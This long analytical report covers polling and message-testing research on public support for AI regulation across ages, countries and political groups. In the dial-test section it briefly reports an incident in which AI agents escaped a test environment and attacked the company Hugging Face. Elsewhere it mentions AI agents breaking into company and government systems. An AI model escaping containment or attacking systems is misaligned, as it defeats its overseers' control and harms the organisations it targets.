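| Source of the figures | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
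|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Regulating AI is urgent | 69% | 84% |
| Fox News, May | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 66% | 88% |
| YouGov and Tech Newsday, May | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% |
| Pointer on AP-NORC, September | AI is moving too fast | 70% | 60% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Negative view of AI | 53% | 32% |

In every row, the youngest group is people under 30. The oldest is people 65 and over, except in the AP-NORC poll, where it starts at 60.

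The polls conflict partly because they asked different questions. Fox News asked about regulation and Annenberg about AI itself, and someone can have a negative view of AI without thinking that government action is urgent. But YouGov and AP-NORC both asked about the pace of AI, with similar answer options, and still found opposite patterns. In May, older people were 15 points more likely than the young to say "too fast", but in September they were 10 points less likely.

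Some of that reversal could be a real change among young people. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that concern about AI has kept rising among adults under 30, while among older adults it rose mainly in the two years after 2021. That would fit the six-point rise in the table, but it would not explain a 19-point fall among older people while the press was reporting that AI agents had broken into the systems of companies and government agencies.

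The apparent shift among Republicans can't explain much of it either. If half of older people and a third of the young are Republicans, a 14-point fall among Republicans would lower the older group's figure by 7 points and the younger group's by about 5. The difference between those falls accounts for only about 2 of the 25 points.

Differences between the samples are a more likely cause, since YouGov relies mainly on volunteers and AP-NORC doesn't. Chance could also contribute. If AP-NORC surveyed about 350 people under 30 and 600 aged 60 or over, the margin of error for the gap between the two groups is about ±9 points, only slightly smaller than the 10-point gap AP-NORC found.

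The age differences seem to depend on whether the question is about AI's effects or its regulation. Young adults are more pessimistic about the effects. Besides the Annenberg result, Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) found them more negative about the next 20 years, while older adults were more often unsure. Older adults were keener on regulation in the Fox poll, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people aged 65 and over agreed more strongly than those under 35 that AI requires regulation. In the other Fox poll, younger voters leaned towards industry oversight, while those over 65 preferred Congress. A pollster could check whether the subject explains the differences by asking the same people both kinds of question.

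Young adults are gloomy about AI even though voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use it monthly. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users had the least negative views of AI (34% negative, compared with 46% of non-users). If use were the main influence on opinion, young adults would be the most positive age group.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Poll questions usually cover one feature of regulation at a time, but a real law combines several. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two policy packages whose features vary at random, and researchers work out how much each feature affects a package's chance of being chosen.

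Suppose a woman sees four pairs of proposals. Each proposal puts either safety or innovation first and has either the government or technology firms write the rules.

| Pair | The proposal she chose | The proposal she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, government | Innovation, firms |
| 2 | Safety, firms | Innovation, government |
| 3 | Innovation, government | Safety, firms |
| 4 | Safety, government | Safety, firms |

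The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose:

marginal mean = (proposals with the feature that people chose) ÷ (all proposals with the feature)

Five of the eight proposals put safety first, and she chose three of them, so the marginal mean for safety is 3/5, or 0.60. The marginal mean is 1/3, or 0.33, for innovation, 3/4, or 0.75, for government, and 1/4, or 0.25, for firms. Over many choices, a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 0.50.

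One person's four choices are too few to measure the effect of a proposal's objective. But the features were assigned at random, so over thousands of choices, proposals that put safety first match the others, on average, in every other respect. The difference between the two marginal means is therefore the effect of the objective.

Both proposals in the fourth pair put safety first, so one had to win and the other lose. Such pairs pull a marginal mean towards 0.50. Without the fourth pair, the figure for safety would have been 2/3.

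### What people in seven countries chose

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels, at least 2,000 in each country. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals for AI rules, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of each use. The proposals differed in whether they would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

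Respondents chose about 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 points. They chose government rules about 3 points more often than company rules, and international rules about 3 points more often than national ones. Whether a proposal put safety or innovation first therefore mattered roughly four times as much as either of these differences. The preference for safety was much the same for all three uses of AI.

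The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same objective in about 43% of pairs. In the other 57%, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time (12.5 ÷ 0.57 gives a gap of 22 points, or 61% to 39%). The same calculation gives about 65% for Americans.

That is still well below the 80% of American voters who put the public first in the Fox News poll. The conjoint may have produced a closer result because people also had to consider who would write the rules and where they would apply. Some respondents also weren't reading closely, which pushes results towards an even split. About 44% of American respondents failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed.

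The preference for government rules is less firm than the preference for safety. It was 4 points larger in the second set of questions people saw than in the first, and 3 points larger in the third than in the first. Since it averaged only about 3 points over all three sets, it must have been close to zero in the first. Many respondents probably had no view on who should write AI rules until the questions made them think about it. The preference for safety didn't change reliably from one set to the next.

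The averages also hide large differences between countries. The last three columns of the table give gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means more people held the opposite view.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Britain | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
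| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but had the weakest preference for safety. If they had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.072), which is above the usual 5% threshold. India's result also narrowly misses that threshold, according to Lundgren and Tallberg's supplement. Both results meet it without the weights that match each sample to its national population, so a small preference for safety may well exist in both countries. Still, the evidence that people in all seven countries put safety first is weak for China and India, the two most populous.

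Support for regulation is especially ambiguous in China, where respondents strongly preferred government rules but cared little whether those rules favoured safety or innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences. They had predicted that people on the left would favour government rules more strongly, but found only limited support for this. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and who should provide for people, so the result doesn't conflict with the party gaps in American polls. A Republican could take her view of AI from her party's leaders without changing her views on public ownership.

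How people saw AI mattered more. Those who thought it risky, thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly.

Elite respondents, meaning those with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, had a safety gap 8.5 points smaller than people with none of these traits, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. Part of their weaker preference for safety may reflect differences between countries. India and China had the largest shares of high-income respondents, 48% and 35%, compared with 13% in the United States, so the elite group probably included many people from the two countries that cared least about safety. Comparing elites with other people within each country would show how much of the difference remains.

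The experiment provides little direct evidence about support for safety standards. It covered AI at work, in policing and in war, so "people's safety" could mean protection from job loss or from wrongful arrest. No proposal mentioned testing a model before release or reporting incidents. A conjoint experiment that varied those duties would be more useful to someone drafting a bill.

### Trust in government

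Bullock and colleagues report that people who trust the government more are also more likely to want it to regulate AI, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link.

Bullock and colleagues analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave between May and July 2023. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. They used regression to estimate how support varied with each factor among people who were alike on the others. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread.

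Among people with similar trust in AI companies, trust in AI systems and perceived risk, those who trusted government more were more supportive of a slowdown and of bans. Each additional standard deviation of trust in government went with 0.16 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.12 more for bans. Perceived risk was linked much more strongly to support, at 0.49 for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans. Age, sex, race, income, education, politics and exposure to AI together explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust and perceived risk to the model raised this to 46%.

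With nothing else held equal, people who reported more trust in governments when asked directly were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28) or bans (−0.20). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people who trust those tend to oppose restrictions. Trust in government is linked to more support only among people with similar trust in AI companies and AI systems. On these figures, a campaigner who sought out people with high trust in government would find fewer supporters than average.

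Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree.

- Bullock and colleagues' main measure of trust combined three questions, two of which asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about general confidence in the government. When Bullock and colleagues used only their direct question about trust, the links fell to 0.08.
- The outcomes differ. Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" commits a person to much less than supporting a ban.
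- Joe Biden was president in 2023 and Donald Trump in December 2025. Trust in government partly reflects who is in charge, so the Americans who trusted it in 2025 were probably different people, with different views on regulation.
- The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate was positive, at 0.12 points on the seven-point scale between people with high and low trust, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.28. A small positive link fits both studies.

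Researchers could test the first two explanations by asking one sample both sets of questions. To test the third, they could first analyse Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents separately, then repeat the questions after the next president takes office.

Trust in government may also matter more to people's choice of regulator than to their support for regulation. In the conjoint experiment, people with high trust in their government more strongly preferred government rules to company rules. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

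### What the German answers add

Support for regulation was high across political groups in the German survey of June 2023. Using a model built from the survey, Cremaschi and colleagues estimated that about 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI, including 94% of those who intended to vote for the left, 88% of those on the right, and 84% of a mixed group that included non-voters. Even among people who thought the planned EU rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

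Cremaschi and colleagues attribute 32.9% of the variance in support to views of the EU rules, more than to any other factor. But their tables of probabilities imply that these views account for only 4% to 5% of the differences between individual answers. The 32.9% seems to be a share of the variation their model can explain, and that variation is small because nearly everyone said yes.

Voting intention mattered more among people who saw AI as a risk. In a separate model of those respondents, support for legal requirements depended directly on both voting intention and views of the EU rules. Among people who saw AI as an opportunity, support depended only on views of the EU rules.

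Fear of losing control of AI was indirectly linked to support for regulation. Of the people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. People who thought the rules were not strict enough were slightly more likely to want legal requirements. But the survey can't show which view came first.

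### Why a correlate is not a lever

None of these correlations shows how to change anyone's mind. Older people support regulation more strongly, but a campaign can't change people's age. Raising perceived risk might not increase support either, even though the two had the strongest link in the American data. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk in the same survey as support, using statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations". Agreeing with that statement and wanting to ban advanced AI may express the same attitude. People may also come to see AI as dangerous because they already dislike the companies that build it. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate cause from effect.

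The conjoint experiment randomly varied whether a proposal put safety first, so it shows that putting safety first made people more likely to choose it. That can help someone design a popular policy. But the experiment did not randomly vary whether people thought AI was risky, so it can't show whether frightening people would make them support the policy.

The same limit applies to the Seismic Foundation's segmentation, which sorts the public into twenty groups. A segmentation groups people who are alike in several ways at once, so a group can include people of different ages and parties. Campaigners can use it to find people who already share their concerns, to avoid spending money on those who don't, and to remember that neither Republicans nor young people are a single audience.

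The groups are less reliable than their names may suggest. Analysts usually choose how many groups to create, and the same answers might have produced ten or thirty. The foundation's survey had about 2,000 respondents per country, so twenty groups would average about 100 people each in any one country. A percentage for a group that size would have a margin of error of about ±10 points.

We also can't tell which message would persuade people from the group they belong to. Finding out would take a randomised experiment in every group. To detect a five-point effect reliably, each experiment would need about 1,600 people who see the message and 1,600 who don't, or 64,000 people across all twenty groups. That is more than four times as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in seven countries.

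## Tests in which people rank or react to arguments

Most campaigns cannot afford a separate randomised experiment for every audience, so many start by asking people to choose between arguments or to react to a speech as they hear it.

### How MaxDiff works

In MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), respondents see several small sets of messages and pick the most and least compelling message in each. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give most of them high marks, which makes it hard to tell good messages from very good ones. MaxDiff prevents this by making respondents name a worst message in every set.

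Suppose 900 people take a test of 18 messages, with 15 questions of four messages each. Each person sees 60 messages, counting repeats, so each message comes up about 3.3 times per person (60 ÷ 18) and 3,000 times overall. The simplest way to score a message is best minus worst:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

The counts in this table are invented.

| Message about | Times shown | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
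|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 3,000 | 1,080 | 480 | +0.20 |
| Mental health | 3,000 | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| Extinction | 3,000 | 550 | 1,000 | −0.15 |

Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero.

This score ignores which rivals a message happened to face. Any two messages appear together in only about 4% of random sets of four, so more than half of the respondents would never compare a given pair directly. Researchers can correct for this with a logit model, which gives each message a strength, u, and assumes that the chance of someone picking message i as best is

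P(i is best) = exp(uᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(uⱼ)

The sum is over the four messages on the screen. For the worst pick, the model replaces u with −u. Software then finds the strengths that make people's actual choices most likely.

Suppose exp(u) is 2 for a message on jobs, 1.5 for one on children, 1 for one on inequality and 0.5 for one on extinction. These add up to 5, so people should pick jobs as best 40% of the time and extinction 10% of the time. For the worst pick, the values become their reciprocals, 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2, which add up to 4.17. People should pick extinction as worst 48% of the time and jobs 12% of the time.

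Adding the same amount to every u leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so MaxDiff can't show whether people found all 18 messages gripping or all of them dull. Even a first or last place doesn't show whether a message persuades anyone. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a message that half the public loves and half hates scores the same as one that hardly anyone notices.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

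Trippenbach and colleagues ran a MaxDiff test on 1,063 Americans from five online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025, using the same design of 18 messages and 15 questions. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

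| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Strongest response to children and jobs |
| Women | Stronger response than men to children |
| People without children | Ranked children second |
| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | Responded most to weapons of mass destruction |

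Existential risk ranked last or second last in most groups, but not among the youngest adults, so the paper's abstract isn't quite right to call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Comparisons between groups also need some care because scores average zero within each group. A high score for jobs among older people means that they preferred jobs to the other themes by a wide margin, not that they were more worried about jobs than younger people were.

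Each theme had only three messages, so its average depends heavily on how well the researchers wrote each one. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," accounts for that theme's entire negative score, since the other two averaged zero. The three messages on children all did about equally well, which makes that result more trustworthy. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages, and another team might have written better ones about extinction.

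The test also doesn't show that people dismiss catastrophic dangers in general. The theme of weapons of mass destruction beat inequality and mental health, which are much closer to everyday life. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised its score. Preventing people from using AI to build such weapons is one of the main purposes of testing advanced models.

Trippenbach and colleagues present the results as evidence of what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only had to pick a message. The researchers' focus groups also give a reason to doubt that the top theme would mobilise people. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. When they talked about children, by contrast, they repeatedly brought up Adam Raine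 and Sewell Setzer, another teenager whose suicide the press had linked to a chatbot.

Concerns can also rank in a different order in polls than in message tests. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% that their child might form a friendship with one.

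The researchers would aim their messages at two of the foundation's twenty segments, partly because people in these segments vote and take part in civic action more than most. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, often have mid-level office jobs and are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost all of their work. "World Guardians" are older and more affluent. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. No MaxDiff results were reported for either segment.

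### Whether fear of death explains the result

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the poor showing of existential risk on three psychological barriers. They explain the first with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and lead them to defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In their view, someone who hears that AI could kill everyone will dismiss the warning to protect herself from the thought. They even suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message.

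The evidence for the theory is too weak to support that claim. In a well-known 1994 experiment, students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged essays for and against the United States. Those who had written about death favoured the pro-American author more strongly. In Many Labs 4, a replication project led by Richard Klein, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment and found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them.

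Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and that part of the data showed an effect once those laboratories were left out. One failed replication can't rule out every effect of thinking about death, but the original effect is evidently hard to reproduce even in a laboratory, so it is a poor basis for predicting how voters will respond to a campaign. Even if the effect is real, it need not hurt the case for regulation, because someone who already distrusts technology companies might defend that view more firmly after a reminder of death.

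The MaxDiff results don't fit the theory well either. Stories about children and chatbots are often about a death, and weapons of mass destruction kill people in large numbers. If people avoided reminders of death, both themes should have ranked lower.

The second barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling. Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly found it, even in educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself seem unrealistic. That may be true of a long scenario such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. But readers don't have to follow a growth curve to understand a short message saying that AI could wipe out humanity. In the polls, about two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too quickly.

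The third barrier is a lack of personal reference. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This fits the low score for extinction, but it should also mean that workers care most about jobs and parents about children. Instead, the strongest response to jobs came from people aged 65 and over, many of them retired, and people without children ranked children second. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, nieces or neighbours. But if personal reference includes effects on other people, it is hard to say which messages lack it.

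A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which the public considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely. Someone who finds a danger implausible will pick a message about it as least compelling, even if thoughts of death don't make them defensive. Campaigners should avoid the subject if people can't bear it, but evidence might help if people find it implausible. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three barriers operates for AI. An experiment could provide some by varying a scenario's deadliness and plausibility independently.

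### A script that builds up to catastrophe

The research firm Engagious's main problem with its first script on AI risk was plausibility. In a dial test, each participant turns a dial up or down while listening to a speech, and a computer averages the positions second by second, so researchers can see which phrases raised or lowered the average. Participants turn their dials before any discussion, so the most talkative person in the room has less influence on the scores than on the conversation that follows.

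Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers one round in late July and another in mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with problems that people already know, including job losses, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. In the second round it then described a real incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Only after that did it turn to future catastrophes, such as people using AI to cause mass harm or AI itself threatening humans. It ended with six policies:

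- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI developers would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In the first round, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious replaced them with the Hugging Face story, which most participants hadn't heard, and reports that it had "a sizable persuasive effect". Many people were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

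The incident may well have made the difference, but this research can't isolate its effect, because Engagious rewrote the whole script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored better. Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants began mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. News about the incident was spreading at the same time. Engagious could have separated these effects by randomly assigning participants to either the new script with the executives' warnings or the old script with the incident.

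The size of the effect is also hard to judge because Engagious gives no dial scores. It doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part. If each group had ten people, a round would have involved 40.

In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, which complicates the case for the whole sequence. So a campaigner who only wants agreement with testing and incident reporting may not need to persuade anyone that AI could be catastrophic. Making the danger believable might still affect how strongly people feel or whether they act, but the dial didn't measure either.

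Conservatives also responded better to specific policies than to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that rules would bind the United States but not China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals accepted the policies too, but one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", and some doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

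Engagious also played a script in favour of rapid AI progress, and participants rejected many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Engagious describes the script's arguments as weak, so this reaction is little evidence of how a capable opponent would do.

A similar problem affects the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), for which 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements in February. The institute reports overwhelming support for human control and for holding companies legally accountable. But it describes the future that voters rejected as an AI race "focused on human replacement", and few AI companies would describe their plans that way.

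### Five messages on a British dial

*UK Compass*, a larger dial test, reports scores. The research organisations Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, with YouGov collecting the data. As respondents listened to recorded messages, they rated each message's persuasiveness from moment to moment, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. They rated each message again after it finished.

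| Message | What it called for | Dial at ten seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Human control of AI, and safeguards now | 53.9 | Above 67.1 |
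| Innovation and growth | Flexible, risk-based rules that favour innovation | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The regulator message is the closest of the five to a safety standard. All six groups of respondents, sorted by their attitudes to AI, became more favourable when the message turned to the regulator's powers. Within 12 seconds, the groups' scores rose by 11 to 18 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest group narrowed from 8.1 points to 2.7. On copyright, the phrase "that's not progress; it's robbery" raised the average score by 11.6 points in eight seconds.

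*UK Compass* describes long-term risk as an argument that people don't engage with. It started and finished lowest on the dial, ending at 66.1. But once people had time to think, innovation and growth came last. The report's "Alarmed Populists", about a fifth of the public, rated the long-term message 77 afterwards, two points below the regulator message. Ratings of the copyright and regulator messages also rose after people finished listening, so some of the recovery isn't specific to long-term risk.

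Low dial scores can be interpreted in more than one way. Two of the six groups dropped below 50 when the workers message described global corporations replacing British workers. The authors take this to mean that people disliked the prospect, not the message, but they interpret low scores on long-term risk as a failure to engage. Either interpretation could apply to both messages, because listeners use the same dial whether they disbelieve a claim or don't want it to come true.

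The authors conclude that the best predictor of a message's success is whether it names who is responsible, describes a concrete harm and offers a clear remedy. This is reasonable advice, but five messages are too few to establish it. The long-term message differed from the regulator message in both the danger it described and the remedy it offered, since "build safeguards now" is much vaguer than a regulator with the power to switch systems off. A fairer test would propose the same regulator in two messages, one warning about loss of control and the other about present harms.

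The focus groups show more clearly what people objected to. One participant called talk of losing control "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss over computers in the year 2000. Another said you could just "pull the plug out and it's gone". Both expressed disbelief, which fits the plausibility explanation better than an explanation based on fear of death. A senior engineer at a technology firm objected to the regulator message for a different reason: he thought "audit" was the wrong idea. He wanted required evaluations, public incident reports and the withdrawal of systems that had caused verified harm, much as in aviation safety.

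The workers message divided people for reasons unrelated to AI. Its patriotic opening raised dial ratings by 12 points in ten seconds, but in two later focus groups, five of nine participants rejected it. A council officer in Birmingham said the message was written about people like her, not for them. An employment lawyer suggested dropping the patriotism and naming workers in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms. The message scored well overall, so national averages would have hidden that objection.

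### Whether to lead with extinction

Given results like these, Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms people already recognise. They hope demands for action on chatbots, jobs and mental health will combine into pressure for general rules, including testing before release, outside audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be seen as one issue, "the environment". They accept that the strategy could get no further than parental controls or age limits, which might satisfy the public without giving anyone power over the most advanced models.

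How well the strategy works probably depends on which harm a campaign starts with. A parent who worries about a chatbot encouraging suicide has a direct reason to want testing before release. An accountant who fears for her job doesn't, because a model can pass every safety test and still replace her. She might reasonably ask for retraining money or a tax on automation instead. So job loss, the theme that came first in the MaxDiff test, may be a poor way to build support for safety standards, and harm to children may be a better one. Participants in that test didn't answer any questions about policy, so the results can't show whether this is true.

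Even a campaign about children could lead to a law that requires testing how chatbots treat distressed teenagers, but not whether the underlying model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Others think advocates should tell the public directly about the danger that worries them most. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". Making videos for a general audience was a change of strategy. The newspaper reports that for a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars mainly on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

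Miotti disagrees with Trippenbach and colleagues about why the extinction argument ranks low. If people are unfamiliar with the argument, its rank should rise as more of them hear it explained properly, but if they are averse to the subject, more exposure won't help much. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. But a headline about a statement signed by scientists explains very little, and many people may never have heard how an AI system could escape human control.

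Noah C. Wilson tested a fuller explanation in a pilot study, which he described on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many supporters of AI safety write. People read a three-minute article on superintelligence, based on AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who must hire adults to run a company. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages cover only people who read the article, so they don't show how many would have reported a change after reading something else. Some participants may also have guessed what answer he hoped for. Still, the result suggests that many people can engage with the subject at least somewhat.

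The public has also heard much more about extinction since the MaxDiff test. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that people outside the AI labs increasingly hear such warnings as a safety alarm. Researchers may use a 10% chance of catastrophe to express deep uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. If Axios is right, existential risk might rank higher in a repeat of the October 2025 test. The repeat would need to use the same 18 messages, because different messages could change the ranking even if people's views had not changed.

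Openness also has a practical advantage. A campaigner who has said from the start that she fears people will lose control of AI can explain why a law on chatbots for teenagers isn't enough. If she has talked only about teenagers, supporters may feel misled when she asks for rules on systems they have never used, and opponents will point out the change.

Some critics object to leading with extinction for a different reason. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that the extinction story suited large AI companies because politicians who repeated it also praised voluntary rules. It suggests that politicians and journalists found extinction more relatable than statistical bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think roughly the opposite about the public, though both could be right about the audiences they describe. Political scientists at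 the University of Zurich have tested the related worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

Campaigners can talk about more than one danger. The Engagious script begins with jobs and children, and also includes a plain warning that AI might threaten humanity. That order is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has compared it with a script that opens with extinction or omits it.

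### Whether message testing manufactures fear

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected to message testing by AI safety groups in two 2023 articles called *The AI Panic Campaign*. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she accuses the groups of testing stories about AI to manipulate the public. She thinks they wanted to bring the fringe idea that AI might exterminate humanity into the mainstream and so win severe restrictions, including surveillance and criminal penalties for AI research. In *2023*, Techdirt's review of that year, she describes the wider effort as an influence campaign backed by technology billionaires.

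Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, makes a nearly opposite complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI", and expects them to move on to warfare, the environment, jobs and children now that extinction has failed to persuade. He says he respects people who sincerely believe that AI may cause extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. An advocate who drops extinction for a more popular subject might answer Weiss-Blatt's criticism but do what Ng objects to.

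Political campaigns and advertisers routinely test messages, and opponents of AI rules can do so too. Polls that present no message also find large majorities worried about AI, so the tests did not create most of the concern they measured. A campaigner with five honest reasons for a policy does nothing wrong by leading with the one listeners care about most. Doctors do much the same when they tell one patient that smoking causes cancer and another that it will make playing with her grandchildren harder.

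Ng's criticism is stronger when the popular reason is weak or exaggerated. He argues that people already think data centres are worse for the environment than they are, and that some companies blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. He compares this to fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to more deaths from air pollution. Ng is not a neutral critic, since he supports federal preemption of state laws that limit AI development, but he is right that a MaxDiff score measures appeal and not accuracy. The score would not show whether the most frightening of 18 messages was also the least accurate, so someone has to check the facts separately.

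Trippenbach and colleagues are open to criticism on this point because they explain that vivid stories can make people overestimate how often a harm occurs, then recommend such stories for raising the salience of AI "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign could use the story of one teenager's death honestly by saying how common such cases are, or that nobody knows. This might make the message less effective, which a test could measure.

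They say openly in their paper that they hope concern over everyday harms will lead to rules against catastrophic ones. But a parent who sees an advert about a chatbot and a suicide probably won't have read the paper.

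## Randomised experiments on how AI risk is described

A ranking test can't show how a message affects people's views, because everyone in the test reads messages. A randomised experiment adds a comparison group that hasn't read any.

### What random assignment adds

To measure how a message changes a person's answer, researchers would need that person's answer both with and without reading it, but they only ever see one. People who happen to have read warnings about AI probably worried more to begin with, so comparing them with people who haven't doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings. If a coin toss decides who reads a warning, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, earlier worries and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. Any difference in their answers must then come from the warning or from luck.

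The estimated treatment effect is a difference between two averages:

effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

The standard error describes how much this difference tends to vary by luck:

standard error = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₀² / n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the message and control groups, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances, which measure how spread out each group's answers are. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes.

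Suppose 1,000 people read a message about testing AI and another 1,000 don't. If 54% of the readers and 50% of the others support testing, the estimated effect is 4 points. The standard error is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 8.4 points. The message may have had no effect or may have persuaded about one reader in twelve.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points in this example. If the true effect is 3 points, the experiment will miss it almost three times out of four. When the experiment does detect the effect, it will overestimate its size, because only estimates above 4.4 points are statistically significant.

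Finding out which of two effective messages works better takes a much larger sample than showing that one of them works. If one raises support by 6 percentage points and the other by 4, researchers need about 9,800 people per message to detect the difference reliably. A campaign that tests each message on a few hundred people could easily pick the weaker one.

Researchers can get more out of a sample by assigning each treatment independently. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026 with support for AI regulation among its outcomes, assigns people to one of three video conditions and separately to one of two information conditions. Everyone then counts towards both comparisons.

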